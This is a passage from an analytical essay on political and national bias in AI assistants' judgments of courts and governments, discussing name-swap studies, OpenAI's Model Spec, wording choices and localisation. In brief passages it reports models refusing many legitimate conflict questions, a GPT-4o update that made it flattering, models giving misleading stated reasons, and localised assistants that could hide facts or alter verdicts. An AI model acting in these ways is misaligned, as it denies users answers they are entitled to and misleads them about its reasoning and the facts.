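A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score in the table, but it refused 21% of the prompts about countries in conflict or tension, usually in both versions. The grader didn't count matching refusals as inconsistent, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly fair. One-sided refusals, however, raised the Qwen models' scores. Qwen3.5-122B refused outright for only one of the two countries in 18% of pairs, and its score falls from 4.96 to 3.56 when pairs with any refusal are left out.

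The evidence that models treat countries unequally is stronger than the evidence about which countries they favour. Among pairs with a clear direction, the grader found that the models favoured Ukraine over Russia in 86% and the United States over China in 76%. In a smaller sample, hiding the countries' names from the grader barely changed the inconsistency scores but cut the share favouring the United States from 79% to 54%, so some of the apparent favouritism may come from the grader.

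Abboud and colleagues tested how models judge what states do to one another, mostly in war, not how they judge courts or laws. A model that judges bombings even-handedly could still excuse one government for dismissing judges and condemn another for doing the same. Researchers could test for this by writing similar pairs of court files.

### Adjusting the answer to the user's nationality

An assistant could also judge countries unequally by telling users what it expects people from their country want to hear. Abboud and colleagues tested this by opening some prompts with "I'm a law student from" the attacking country and others with the same phrase naming the target country. On a scale from −1 (always away from the user's country) to 1 (always towards it), the models' average shifts ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only Qwen3.5-397B's was statistically significant. MiniMax-M2.7's answers moved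 towards the user's country in 33% of pairs and away from it in 23%. Mentioning a nationality therefore changed many answers, but not reliably in favour of the user's country. However, both Qwen models judged the attacker less harshly when the user came from there than when the user gave no nationality.

Besides judging countries differently, a model could help people of some nationalities more readily than others. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PowerBench* by sending 24 American and Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, varying the nationalities of the user and the other party. Swapping the American and Chinese parties changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. The models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, and the researchers detected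 no tendency for models to side with their developer's country.

Martorell and colleagues also found that swapping two countries' names at once can hide unequal treatment that changing one name at a time would reveal. Models refused more often when the user came from China or one of its allies, and also when the other party did. In requests that shifted no power, these two effects cancelled out when the names were swapped, so a researcher who tested only the swap would have missed both.

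A user's nationality can be a good reason to change what an answer covers. A Kenyan who wants to sue her landlord may need to know which court to go to, while a foreign investor may need to know whether Kenya enforces foreign judgments. But the model should give both of them the same assessment of how independent Kenya's judges are.

### Loyalty to the developer's country

Loaiza and colleagues found signs of home bias in ratings of press freedom, and other researchers have looked for it in attitudes to leaders and conflicts. For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models in March 2025 to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest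 of the places tested. Mistral, the French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did.

DeepSeek rates Xi more favourably than the other three models do, but it doesn't favour him over the other leaders it rated, so whether it favours China depends on the comparison. Neither comparison shows that it treats China unfairly, because leaders have different records and the other models are not a neutral baseline.

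Chang and colleagues also told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false claims about that leader. The models agreed more with flattering claims, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears, when told to take a more favourable attitude. This suggests that favouritism can make a model less accurate, though it doesn't show how often that happens when models aren't told what attitude to take.

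*The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025), an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared how five models from the United States, France and China answered ten prompts on international affairs when told to take a firm position. ByteDance's Doubao kept close to Beijing's official line, and Meta's Llama sometimes answered as if it spoke for the US government. But a model's country of origin did not reliably predict its answers. Llama and Doubao both condemned NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as illegal, while the French model Mistral defended it.

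Ülgen used only ten prompts, and developers have since replaced the models he tested. He also didn't ask matching questions about different countries. For example, he asked whether China had benefited unfairly from globalisation, but not whether the United States had. His results show that the models disagreed with one another, but not that any of them held countries to different standards.

Swapping the countries' roles in a scenario provides better evidence. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small models before and after post-training. In one scenario, a country's military aircraft enters another's airspace and is shot down, and the model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear leaning for or against China before post-training, but afterwards it favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1.

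Bladon and Bent report that post-training moved six of the seven models towards their developer's region. For the three Western models, though, this was only a shift against China, which isn't the same as favouring France or the United States. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The paper's title also goes too far in ruling out the training data as the source, since a model may have absorbed a preference from its training text that appears in forced choices only after post-training. Waight and colleagues showed that scripted news in the training text can by itself reverse a verdict.

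### When a country's name is evidence

Name-swap tests assume that the name shouldn't affect the answer. Sometimes it should. Suppose a court acquits a minister of taking bribes, and a user asks whether the court is independent. Nothing in the file shows whether the minister was guilty. Suppose also that independent courts acquit ministers in 40% of such cases, while courts under government control acquit them in 90%. From what it knows of their records, an assistant starts out 90% confident that country A's courts are independent and 30% confident that country B's are. Bayes' rule gives its confidence after the acquittal:

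new confidence = (old confidence × 0.4) ÷ (old confidence × 0.4 + (1 − old confidence) × 0.9)

This is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.09), or 80%, for country A and 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.63), or 16%, for country B. If the courts had convicted the minister instead, the same rule would apply with 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the ruling | 90% | 30% |
| After an acquittal | 80% | 16% |
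| After a conviction | 98% | 72% |

After the acquittal, the assistant should say that A's court is probably independent and B's probably isn't. This would count as bias under a name-swap test, since the files are identical except for the name. But the assistant gave the acquittal the same weight in both countries, multiplying the odds of independence by 4/9, from 9:1 to 4:1 for A and from 3:7 to 4:21 for B. To reach the same conclusion about both courts, it would have to ignore everything else it knows about them.

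Swapping the country's name in a question detects bias when the name gives the model no information relevant to the answer. For example, the law on bombing an apartment building to kill one militant is the same for every government, so the model's legal analysis should be the same too. But to judge whether a minister dismissed a judge in revenge, the model needs facts that the question may not include, such as what happened to other judges who ruled against him. If its answer changes with the country's name, that may be because it knows such facts about one of the countries.

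Even Poli-Bias sometimes penalises a model for using what it knows about a country. When the scenario had Yemen drop the bomb on Eastville, Qwen3.5-397B objected that Yemen's forces have no such capability, but it raised no objection when the scenario had Saudi Arabia drop it. The grader counted this as favouring Yemen. The objection may be correct, but it was irrelevant because the user had asked how the law applies to the events described. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to assume that the stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points and Qwen3.5-397B's by 0.58.

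One of the tests by Choi and colleagues has a similar flaw, even though they want models to reflect countries' real behaviour. They took resolutions that the UN Security Council had adopted, told models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which permanent member had cast it. The models mostly named Russia. Choi and colleagues call this bias because nobody had vetoed the resolutions. But Russia is a sensible guess for a model that accepts the false premise, because Russia and the Soviet Union have together cast more vetoes than any other member. Another of their tests, which is fairer, asks models to vote as each country on 66 resolutions that failed, then checks the answers against the country's actual votes.

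Fairness researchers encountered this problem before they applied such tests to countries. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "black power" and "white power", slogans one word apart that a filter for abusive comments should treat differently. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring differences between groups. They also found that telling models to be unbiased could make their answers worse. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. An assistant told to be unbiased about countries might similarly say that the courts of Norway and Turkmenistan are equally independent.

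Some of the differences that name swaps reveal are hard to defend as knowledge about the countries. Bladon and Bent repeated their test with eight invented countries, which have no record for a model to know about. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most. The models may have applied their beliefs about China or Britain to these countries, but a swap test should catch a model that judges a country by the sound of its name.

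In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the stated nationality of a text's author. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when told that "a person" had written it, and at 0% when told that "a person from China" had. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. An author's nationality may be evidence of what she believes, but it doesn't affect whether her argument is good.

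### Priors that come from reputation

A critic can reply that the assistant's 30% for country B may only reflect a bad reputation absorbed from unfair news coverage or indices. If B's actual record justified 60%, the acquittal should leave the assistant 40% confident in B's courts, not 16%. The assistant could also count the acquittal twice, if news of it had already helped lower its confidence to 30%. And if the assistant publishes its low opinion widely enough, it adds to the reputation that later models learn from.

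This is a serious objection to using an unexamined prior, but it doesn't justify starting every country at 50%. That would ignore well-documented records and overrate governments that have jailed judges for years. An assistant can instead base its starting point on evidence it can cite, such as how often B's courts have ruled against ministers and whether the government obeyed. It should also update on new evidence, because it will never notice a reform if it dismisses each conviction of a minister as a show trial. After two independent convictions of ministers, its confidence in B's courts should rise from 30% to about 94%, close to the figure for A.

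A conviction is sometimes part of a purge. Where a ruling party uses the courts against its own rivals, controlled courts may convict ministers often, so a conviction is weaker evidence of judicial independence. An assistant can fairly give the same ruling less weight in such a country, but it needs evidence of the purges.

Researchers could test for this by asking a model how confident it is that a country's courts are independent, before and after it reads the file. Suppose an acquittal lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 88% for one country and from 30% to 5% for another. The odds of independence fall by about a fifth in the first case and by almost nine-tenths in the second. The different starting points can't explain that gap, so facts about the two countries would have to justify it.

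Developers could also train or instruct assistants to check whether a difference is relevant before deciding what follows from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often treat groups identically because it is an easy shortcut. In their method, a model first decides whether the situation calls for treating groups differently, then answers the question. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this method was best at recognising relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations. The benchmarks concerned social groups, not countries, but the same steps would suit questions about courts. Whether dismissing a judge without a hearing breaches the UN's principles doesn't depend on the country, but the country is relevant to judging whether the dismissal was retaliation. However, when Zhang and colleagues corrected the models' answers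 to the first step, the final decisions sometimes failed to improve or got worse.

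## Whether to give a verdict, and how to word it

An assistant could apply one standard to every country and still not state its conclusions. It could report that a minister dismissed three judges, list their earlier rulings against the government, and leave the user to decide whether the courts are independent. People who favour this restraint think an assistant should withhold its verdict even if it judges every court correctly.

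### The case for restraint

Those who think assistants shouldn't give verdicts argue that a few companies answer political questions for a very large number of people, so any opinion their assistants share will spread far. Citizens should form their own political opinions, they say, rather than get them from a few companies. They also argue that a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou has no standing to judge the courts of Kenya or Hungary. They conclude that an assistant should supply facts and leave the verdict to the people who live under those courts.

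The worry about scale has some experimental support. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short text on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one answer. Those people argued for that answer more often and were more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

Replacing many columnists with one assistant doesn't raise the average number of people misled, though. Suppose 100 columnists each have 10,000 readers, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a country's courts. On average they mislead 200,000 of their million readers. An assistant with the same error rate and a million users also misleads 200,000 on average, but it does so through a 20% chance of misleading all of them at once. Someone misled by a columnist can find plenty of people who read something better, while someone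 misled by the assistant may not. This is a good reason for an assistant to show its evidence, so that someone can catch the mistake, and to say less when the evidence is thin. It is a weaker reason for silence, because a refusal also reaches all million users.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document that sets out how its models should behave, describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". That is a reason to let citizens reach their own verdicts, but it applies to some questions more than others. A country's voters should decide whether judges can strike down a popular land reform, and an assistant that gave all of them the same answer would be campaigning. But whether the minister gave the three judges a hearing is a question of fact, and knowing the answer helps voters form a better opinion.

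A defender of restraint can reply that people don't keep the two kinds of question apart. A voter who asks just before a referendum on court reform whether the present courts are corrupt may take "yes" as advice on how to vote. An assistant then has good reason to give the number of judges convicted of taking bribes and leave out the word "corrupt". But many people who ask about a country's courts can't vote there, and an importer deciding whether to sign a contract isn't forming a political opinion that needs protecting.

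The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Casting the First Stone" (2006) that critics can lose the standing to condemn an act, even if the act is wrong, when they have done something similar or share responsibility for it. His argument is about condemnation, whereas a user in Nairobi who asks an American assistant whether Kenyan judges take bribes is asking for information. Standing matters more when an assistant volunteers criticism.

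A developer's interests are probably a bigger problem than its nationality. A developer has a motive to please a government that buys its software, or a country's highest court that is hearing its lawsuit. A local developer may have an even stronger motive if the government can withdraw its licence.

### The case for answering

People on the other side reply that withholding a conclusion influences users too. If an assistant gives two views equal space when the evidence mostly supports one, users will think the matter is more open than it is. Journalists call this false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported in 2004 that about half the global warming articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes, though climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted a human contribution.

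Derek Koehler tested how false balance affects readers in 2016. He told all the participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and he also showed some participants a comment from one expert on each side. Those who saw the comments were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts agreed from issues on which they didn't, even though they had the full count. An assistant therefore can't correct false balance just by adding "most experts disagree" to two paragraphs of equal length.

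Giving two sides equal space is false balance only when the evidence clearly favors one of them. If the official gazette records that a minister dismissed three judges, an assistant misleads the user by giving his denial as much space as the claim that he dismissed them. But an assistant that gives equal space to the arguments for electing judges and for appointing them may be describing the disagreement accurately.

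A second argument for answering is that silence helps whoever controls the user's other sources. OpenAI accepts this in its Model Spec, where it writes under the heading "No topic is off limits" that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In one example, about Tiananmen Square, the approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and explains that China still censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and an answer that describes the square as a tourist site.

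An assistant's refusal to assess a country's courts matters more where users have few other sources. A Dane can read several newspapers that assess Denmark's courts, while a user in Turkmenistan may have only state television. But Waight and colleagues found that models learn from state-scripted text and repeat its judgments, so where the government controls the news, a confident verdict could serve it better than a refusal would. An answer is better than a refusal only if the assistant has evidence the government doesn't control.

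The most practical argument for giving a verdict is that people need assessments to decide what to do. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty can't do much with the constitution, forty rulings and a table of judicial appointments. A lawyer would tell her what they mean for her case. She needs a conclusion about cases like hers rather than an overall verdict on the country's courts, because courts that obey the government in political trials may still be fair in ordinary theft cases.

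The two sides are therefore often addressing different questions. Restraint makes most sense when a verdict depends on how people weigh competing values, or when nobody asked for one. A model has little reason to hold back when a user asks whether a court meets a stated standard and the evidence is good.

### OpenAI's rule

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if the question is about a fundamental violation of human rights, such as whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, they should state clearly that the violation is wrong.

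Questions about institutions fit the rule unevenly.

| Question | What the rule asks for |
|---|---|
| Did the minister dismiss three judges? | An answer based on evidence |
| Should judges be able to strike down statutes? | The main positions, without a stance |
| May the police torture suspects? | A plain statement that torture is wrong |
| Are the courts independent? | Unclear, because "independent" both describes and evaluates |

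The last question is the one people are most likely to ask. A model can make it factual by defining "independent", but the rule doesn't require this. A cautious model might treat the question as a moral one and give two opposing views, even though court records could largely settle it.

The Spec also says models should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but these two criteria can conflict. In a country where the government controls the news, most people may accept an official account that has little evidence behind it. OpenAI adds that significant views count particularly when reliable sources support them, which helps, but someone still has to decide which sources are reliable. The Spec also tells models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless they are quoting or citing a specific source, so a model that isn't allowed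 to call a government corrupt can still quote someone who does.

OpenAI concedes that under this rule its models may stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong, and says that an assistant's goal is to assist humanity rather than shape it. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override the default of objectivity, so that a change of viewpoint stays visible. This protects the person who gives the instruction, but that person may be a developer who built an app on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know about the instruction.

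### The jirga, the supreme court and the secret police

In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. OpenAI approves an answer that describes a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan that settles disputes under Pashtun customary law. According to this answer, people value jirgas for "locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions", especially where formal courts are hard to reach. It mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards, then adds that jirgas remain important to many communities. OpenAI rejects an answer that calls a jirga a tribal council and says that jirgas "should likely be supplanted by modern courts". OpenAI objects that this answer is judgmental and shows no respect for the culture.

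The rejected answer is also bad for simpler reasons. The user asked for a definition and got advice on reforming Afghan justice, with no argument for it. The advice also overlooks that the Taliban have run the courts since August 2021 and have removed the country's women judges. Someone who cares about women's rights could reasonably doubt that replacing jirgas with those courts would be progress.

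But the approved answer is also slanted. It praises jirgas twice, criticises them once and ends on the praise, without naming any admirers or critics. Its phrase about human rights standards is too vague to tell a reader what the critics object to. Jirga members are almost always men, and some jirgas have settled feuds by ordering one family to give a girl in marriage to the other. Pakistan's criminal law forbids settling feuds this way, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that jirgas may mediate between people who agree to it but may not act as courts.

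Suppose the user had asked whether jirgas treat women fairly. Under OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights, a model should probably say plainly that handing over a girl to end a feud is wrong. It could add that in surveys before 2021 Afghans tended to trust jirgas more than state courts. Neither statement requires a verdict on jirgas in general.

The weakness of the approved answer is easier to see when the same pattern is applied to a supreme court. The answer would say that citizens value the court for its role in the constitution, that some of its rulings have drawn criticism, and that it remains important to many people. That description fits the supreme courts of Norway and Venezuela equally well. Antonio Canova and colleagues reviewed more than 45,000 rulings by Venezuela's highest court from 2004 to 2013 and found that it practically never ruled against the government. An answer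 about that court's independence would be nearly useless if it left this out.

OpenAI would presumably want the Venezuelan evidence included, since its rule for factual questions requires it. But the Spec also calls for cultural context and respect when a model discusses "less mainstream" traditions and institutions. A jirga is mainstream in much of eastern Afghanistan, where the US Supreme Court is the less mainstream one. If a model gives context and respect to the jirga but evidence to a supreme court, it treats the court as normal and the jirga as folklore. Users would then learn less about what jirgas do wrong and less about the history that explains how a supreme court works.

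The pattern becomes absurd when applied to a secret police force. A model would answer that many officials valued East Germany's Stasi for preserving social order, though some of its methods drew criticism. OpenAI's exception should prevent this answer, since the Stasi persecuted people for their opinions, but its only examples are genocide and slavery. The Spec lists torture, persecution and mass surveillance elsewhere, as harms that models must never help to cause rather than as things they should condemn.

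Detention without trial is harder to judge. Many human rights lawyers would call it a grave violation when it is long, but India's constitution expressly allows preventive detention within limits. A model can judge each practice separately in such cases. It can condemn the torture of detainees, report how long the police hold people without charge, and set out the dispute over whether a democracy should ever allow detention without trial. The same method works for a jirga that hands over a girl in one case and settles an irrigation dispute in another.

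### The October 2026 version

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced its rulebook with a version based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version keeps the default on contested subjects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that a request for a viewpoint has to be explicit, and that the model shouldn't infer one from what it supposes the user prefers.

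This doesn't settle which questions ask the model to take a side. "What do you think of Hungary's courts?" clearly asks for one, but "Are Hungary's courts independent?" may only be a request for information. A model that treats the second question as an invitation to debate will probably answer it worse.

The value of human agency can support either giving a verdict or withholding one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assessment of the courts helps a defendant understand and act, but a voter may choose more freely without one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions of the spec line by line, judges them similar in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have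 obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The older jirga example has the same fault, because hardly anyone would defend the rejected answer. It doesn't show a model what to do when a user asks for an assessment and the evidence is damning.

An earlier change may matter more for questions about governments. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user who asks why Singapore's judges are so corrupt assumes that they are corrupt, which the indicators contradict. A model that responds by listing the causes of judicial corruption implicitly gives the verdict that the judges are corrupt.

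A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. As Constantin notes, OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering despite OpenAI's rule against it. A flattering assistant may tell a government's supporters that the courts are fine and tell its opponents that the same courts are a disgrace.

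### Four wordings of one assessment

Once an assistant decides to answer, it still has to choose its words. Suppose again that the evidence shows a minister dismissed three judges without a hearing, each within months of a ruling against a ministry.

| Wording | Example | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed verdict | "The courts are not independent." | A clear conclusion | The standard, the evidence and its date |
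| Attributed finding | "V-Dem's experts rate the high court as usually deferring to the government." | Who made the judgment | Why the assistant chose this source |
| Conditional judgment | "By the standard of the UN's Basic Principles, the courts fall short." | The criteria | Whether those criteria suit the question |
| Own view with reasons | "I don't think the courts are independent, because the minister dismissed three judges who had ruled against the government." | A conclusion and an argument to check | Where the assistant's view came from |

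An unattributed verdict works well only when reasonable standards lead to the same conclusion. By nearly every serious standard, North Korea's courts are dependent on the ruling party, and attributing this to "some observers" makes it sound like a rumour.

Attributing a verdict to a source looks modest, so it can lead readers to accept a verdict they would have questioned if the assistant had stated it directly. Singapore came first for government capability in the 2026 Chandler index but 39th of 140 for fundamental rights in the World Justice Project's 2022 index. An assistant could quote either result accurately and add no opinion, yet the user would get a very different impression of the country depending on which one it quoted. Vague attribution gives the assistant even more freedom, because it can nearly always find "critics" or "experts" who hold the view it is presenting.

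An assistant can guard against picking sources that suit its own view by choosing them before it looks at their results. For questions about judicial independence, it might always check the relevant parts of the World Justice Project's index and V-Dem's data, along with the national court record, whichever country the user names. If it would have dropped a source for reaching the opposite conclusion, it is using that source only to support a view it already held.

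A conditional judgment is more informative because a user who rejects the standard still learns something. But almost any court passes by some standard. Courts that obey the ruling party do well on party loyalty, for example, and a hurried reader may remember only that they did well. The assistant should therefore explain why it chose the standard. If another plausible standard would reverse the verdict, as with the daughter's inheritance in Kenya, it should mention that too. It should drop the condition when no plausible standard would change the verdict. "By the standard of the UN convention against torture, torture is wrong" is accurate, but it suggests that the answer might change under a different treaty.

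The assistant's argument is easiest to challenge when it gives its own view with reasons. The user can check whether the dismissals happened and whether the judges had reached retirement age. But the word "I" may mislead her. A columnist who writes "I think" draws on her own experience, while the assistant's view comes from training text and its developer's choices, and it may be giving the same view to a million other users. Its stated reasons also may not be what led it to that view. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could be swayed by an irrelevant pattern, such as "A" being the right answer to every example question, and then justify their answers without mentioning it. The stated reasons can still be good, so a user should judge them as she would an argument in an unsigned editorial.

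### How readers take hedges and citations

Experiments suggest that an assistant's wording affects how much people rely on it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine, some of which were wrong. When the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted them less, agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. An assistant that is unsure about a court may therefore do better to say "I'm not sure" than to say the situation "remains unclear".

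But medical questions usually have a right answer, whereas a verdict on a court can depend on the standard used to judge it. "I'm not sure" is accurate when the assistant doesn't know why the minister dismissed the judges. When it knows all the relevant facts and the verdict still depends on the standard, "I'm not sure" would wrongly suggest that more research could settle the question. If the assistant hedged every answer, users also couldn't tell which verdicts to doubt.

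Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones, but that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. So an assistant that gives a weak verdict with six sources and four paragraphs of reasons may persuade more people than one that gives a strong verdict in two sentences. One precise source that a user can check in a minute protects against misplaced trust better than a long list does.

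Researchers could test the four wordings by writing assessments of courts in countries that participants know little about, making half of them wrong, and giving each participant one wording. A week later, they could ask participants what they believe, which standard the answer used and who supplied the evidence. If people remember the verdict but forget the condition, conditional judgments protect them less than the wording suggests.

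### An answer about Singapore

Singapore is a good test because its scores differ so much between order and rights. Suppose a user asks only, "Does Singapore have a strong rule of law?" An assistant could answer:

> Yes, if you mean clear laws, honest officials and courts that handle ordinary cases reliably. If you also mean strong protection for political rights, Singapore is noticeably weaker. The World Justice Project ranked it 14th of 143 countries overall and second for absence of corruption in 2026, but 39th of 140 for fundamental rights in 2022. A court jailed a former minister, S. Iswaran, in October 2024 for accepting gifts and obstructing justice. But the government can detain people without trial under the Internal Security Act, and since 1989 judges have been able to review only whether it followed the procedure. It is harder to tell how independent the courts are in political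 cases. Ruling-party leaders have often won defamation suits against opponents, which could reflect pressure on judges, strict defamation law or strong cases. The government argues that firm laws protect social harmony. Critics such as the legal scholar Jothie Rajah argue that it uses legal procedure to silence opponents, so even its good record on procedure makes it look better than it is.

The first two sentences give a verdict under each of two standards, so a user who stops there still knows that the answer depends on what she means. Most of the evidence has a date, but the defamation suits should have dates too. The rights ranking is four years older than the other two, so an assistant with web search should replace it with the latest one. The answer rightly limits its uncertainty to political cases. It includes Rajah's objection because it challenges both the favourable and unfavourable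 halves of the verdict.

Another writer could still dispute some of the choices in the answer. It leaves out the death penalty for drug trafficking, which some people would put first. It mentions one jailed minister, but a single conviction can't show that the courts would convict the next one.

If the user explains why she is asking, the assistant should choose facts that suit her purpose but keep the same assessment. In each version below, the courts are reliable in ordinary cases and their independence in political cases is disputed. The assistant should wait for her to say what she needs, because if it guesses from her name or nationality, it could give an investor an answer meant for a refugee.

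For an asylum applicant, the country's overall rank is almost irrelevant:

> Singapore's courts are reliable in most ordinary cases, but an asylum claim depends on what could happen to you. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, you need a well-founded fear of persecution because of your race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. People dispute how independent Singapore's courts are in political cases. In 2017 a US immigration judge granted asylum to a Singaporean blogger, Amos Yee, after finding that Singapore had persecuted him for his political opinions. Singapore's government said it had punished him for attacking religions. His case doesn't decide yours, so it would help to find recent evidence about people in your position. An asylum lawyer can tell you which country's rules apply. What do you fear would happen if you went back?

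The closing question helps her more than another ranking would, because the assistant can't assess her risk until it knows whether she is a protester, a conscientious objector or someone fleeing a violent husband.

An investor needs to know about contracts, and about the point at which business becomes politics:

> Singapore's courts are generally a reliable place to settle a commercial dispute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2026 dashboard gives the country 78.0 out of 100 for the rule of law as it affects business, 21st of 149 markets. That score doesn't measure free speech. If you plan to run a news site, you could be affected by a 2019 law that lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. The courts' independence in political cases is also disputed, so it would be worth asking a local lawyer about any dispute that might involve senior politicians. For an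 ordinary supply contract, the choice between court and arbitration will probably matter more.

A student writing an essay has no contract to sign or hearing to prepare for, and forming her own judgment is the point of the exercise. The case for restraint is therefore stronger here, and the assistant can spend more of its answer on the argument:

> Most observers agree that Singapore's courts are reliable in ordinary cases but disagree about political ones. Whether that amounts to a strong rule of law depends partly on your definition. Joseph Raz's account leaves out most human rights, while Tom Bingham's includes them. Bingham would object to the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial, on grounds of liberty. Raz might object too, because he wanted courts to be able to review what officials do, and the Act limits that review. So it's too simple to say that Singapore passes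 Raz's test and fails Bingham's. Jothie Rajah's *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012) makes the critics' case, and Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon's speeches on the role of the courts offer a defence. Both could help you decide which definition you can defend.

If the student then asks which definition the assistant finds more convincing, the assistant can give its view and its reasons, and tell her the best objection.

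## Government demands and localised assistants

In July 2020 Singapore's High Court fined the economist Li Shengwu S$15,000 for a Facebook post that called the country's court system "pliant". A company whose assistant made the same claim might have to defend it in those courts. Governments can also block an assistant, or ask its developer for a version that suits them better. Localisation means adapting an assistant to one country's language, laws, culture or official wishes. It includes changes that nearly everyone welcomes and changes that deceive users.

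### Four forms of localisation

Suppose a user asks whether her country's courts are independent, and a minister there has dismissed three judges who ruled against the government. A developer could localise the answer in any of these ways.

| Form | What happens to the answer | Can the user tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | It appears in her language | Yes, but she may not notice a shift in meaning |
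| Supplying local law and facts | It names the right court and the rules on dismissing judges | Usually, and she can check the statute |
| Removing what local law forbids | It leaves out the three dismissals | Only if the assistant tells her |
| Changing the verdict | It calls the courts independent | Hardly ever, because it looks like any other answer |

Removal is easy to notice when the assistant refuses the whole question, but much harder when it writes four paragraphs about judges' salaries and terms of office and leaves out the dismissals. Removal can also change the verdict without anyone ordering a different one. If the assistant loses every fact that counts against the courts and then fairly weighs the rest, it will conclude that the courts are independent.

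### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its approach in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* on 6 February 2026. It wants governments to adapt its models instead of building their own. It was already testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Under the policy, localisation may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify anything added.

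This rules out the fourth form of localisation and makes the third visible, which is more than most companies have promised. But tone and substance are hard to separate in words such as "corrupt", which both describe and judge. If an assistant writes that a minister "received irregular payments" instead of calling him corrupt, OpenAI could call this a change of tone, even though many readers would judge him less harshly.

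The promise about balance also conflicts with obeying the law, because an answer that omits the three dismissals has a different balance of facts, with or without a notice. The most natural reading is that OpenAI won't choose to tilt an answer and will tell users when a law has forced it to. How much this helps users depends on how specific the notice is. A government may object to "This answer omits information about the dismissal of judges" because it nearly reveals what was removed. If the notice says only "This answer omits some content about the judiciary", users can't tell whether the omission is trivial or serious.

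OpenAI's red lines, which include bans on helping with persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale manipulation, apply wherever anyone uses its models. The promises about facts and notices apply only to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so they do not cover an app that a ministry builds on an OpenAI model.

### The talks with Abu Dhabi

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. An investment firm that G42 backs owns shares in OpenAI. OpenAI officials said the version was for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content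 restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

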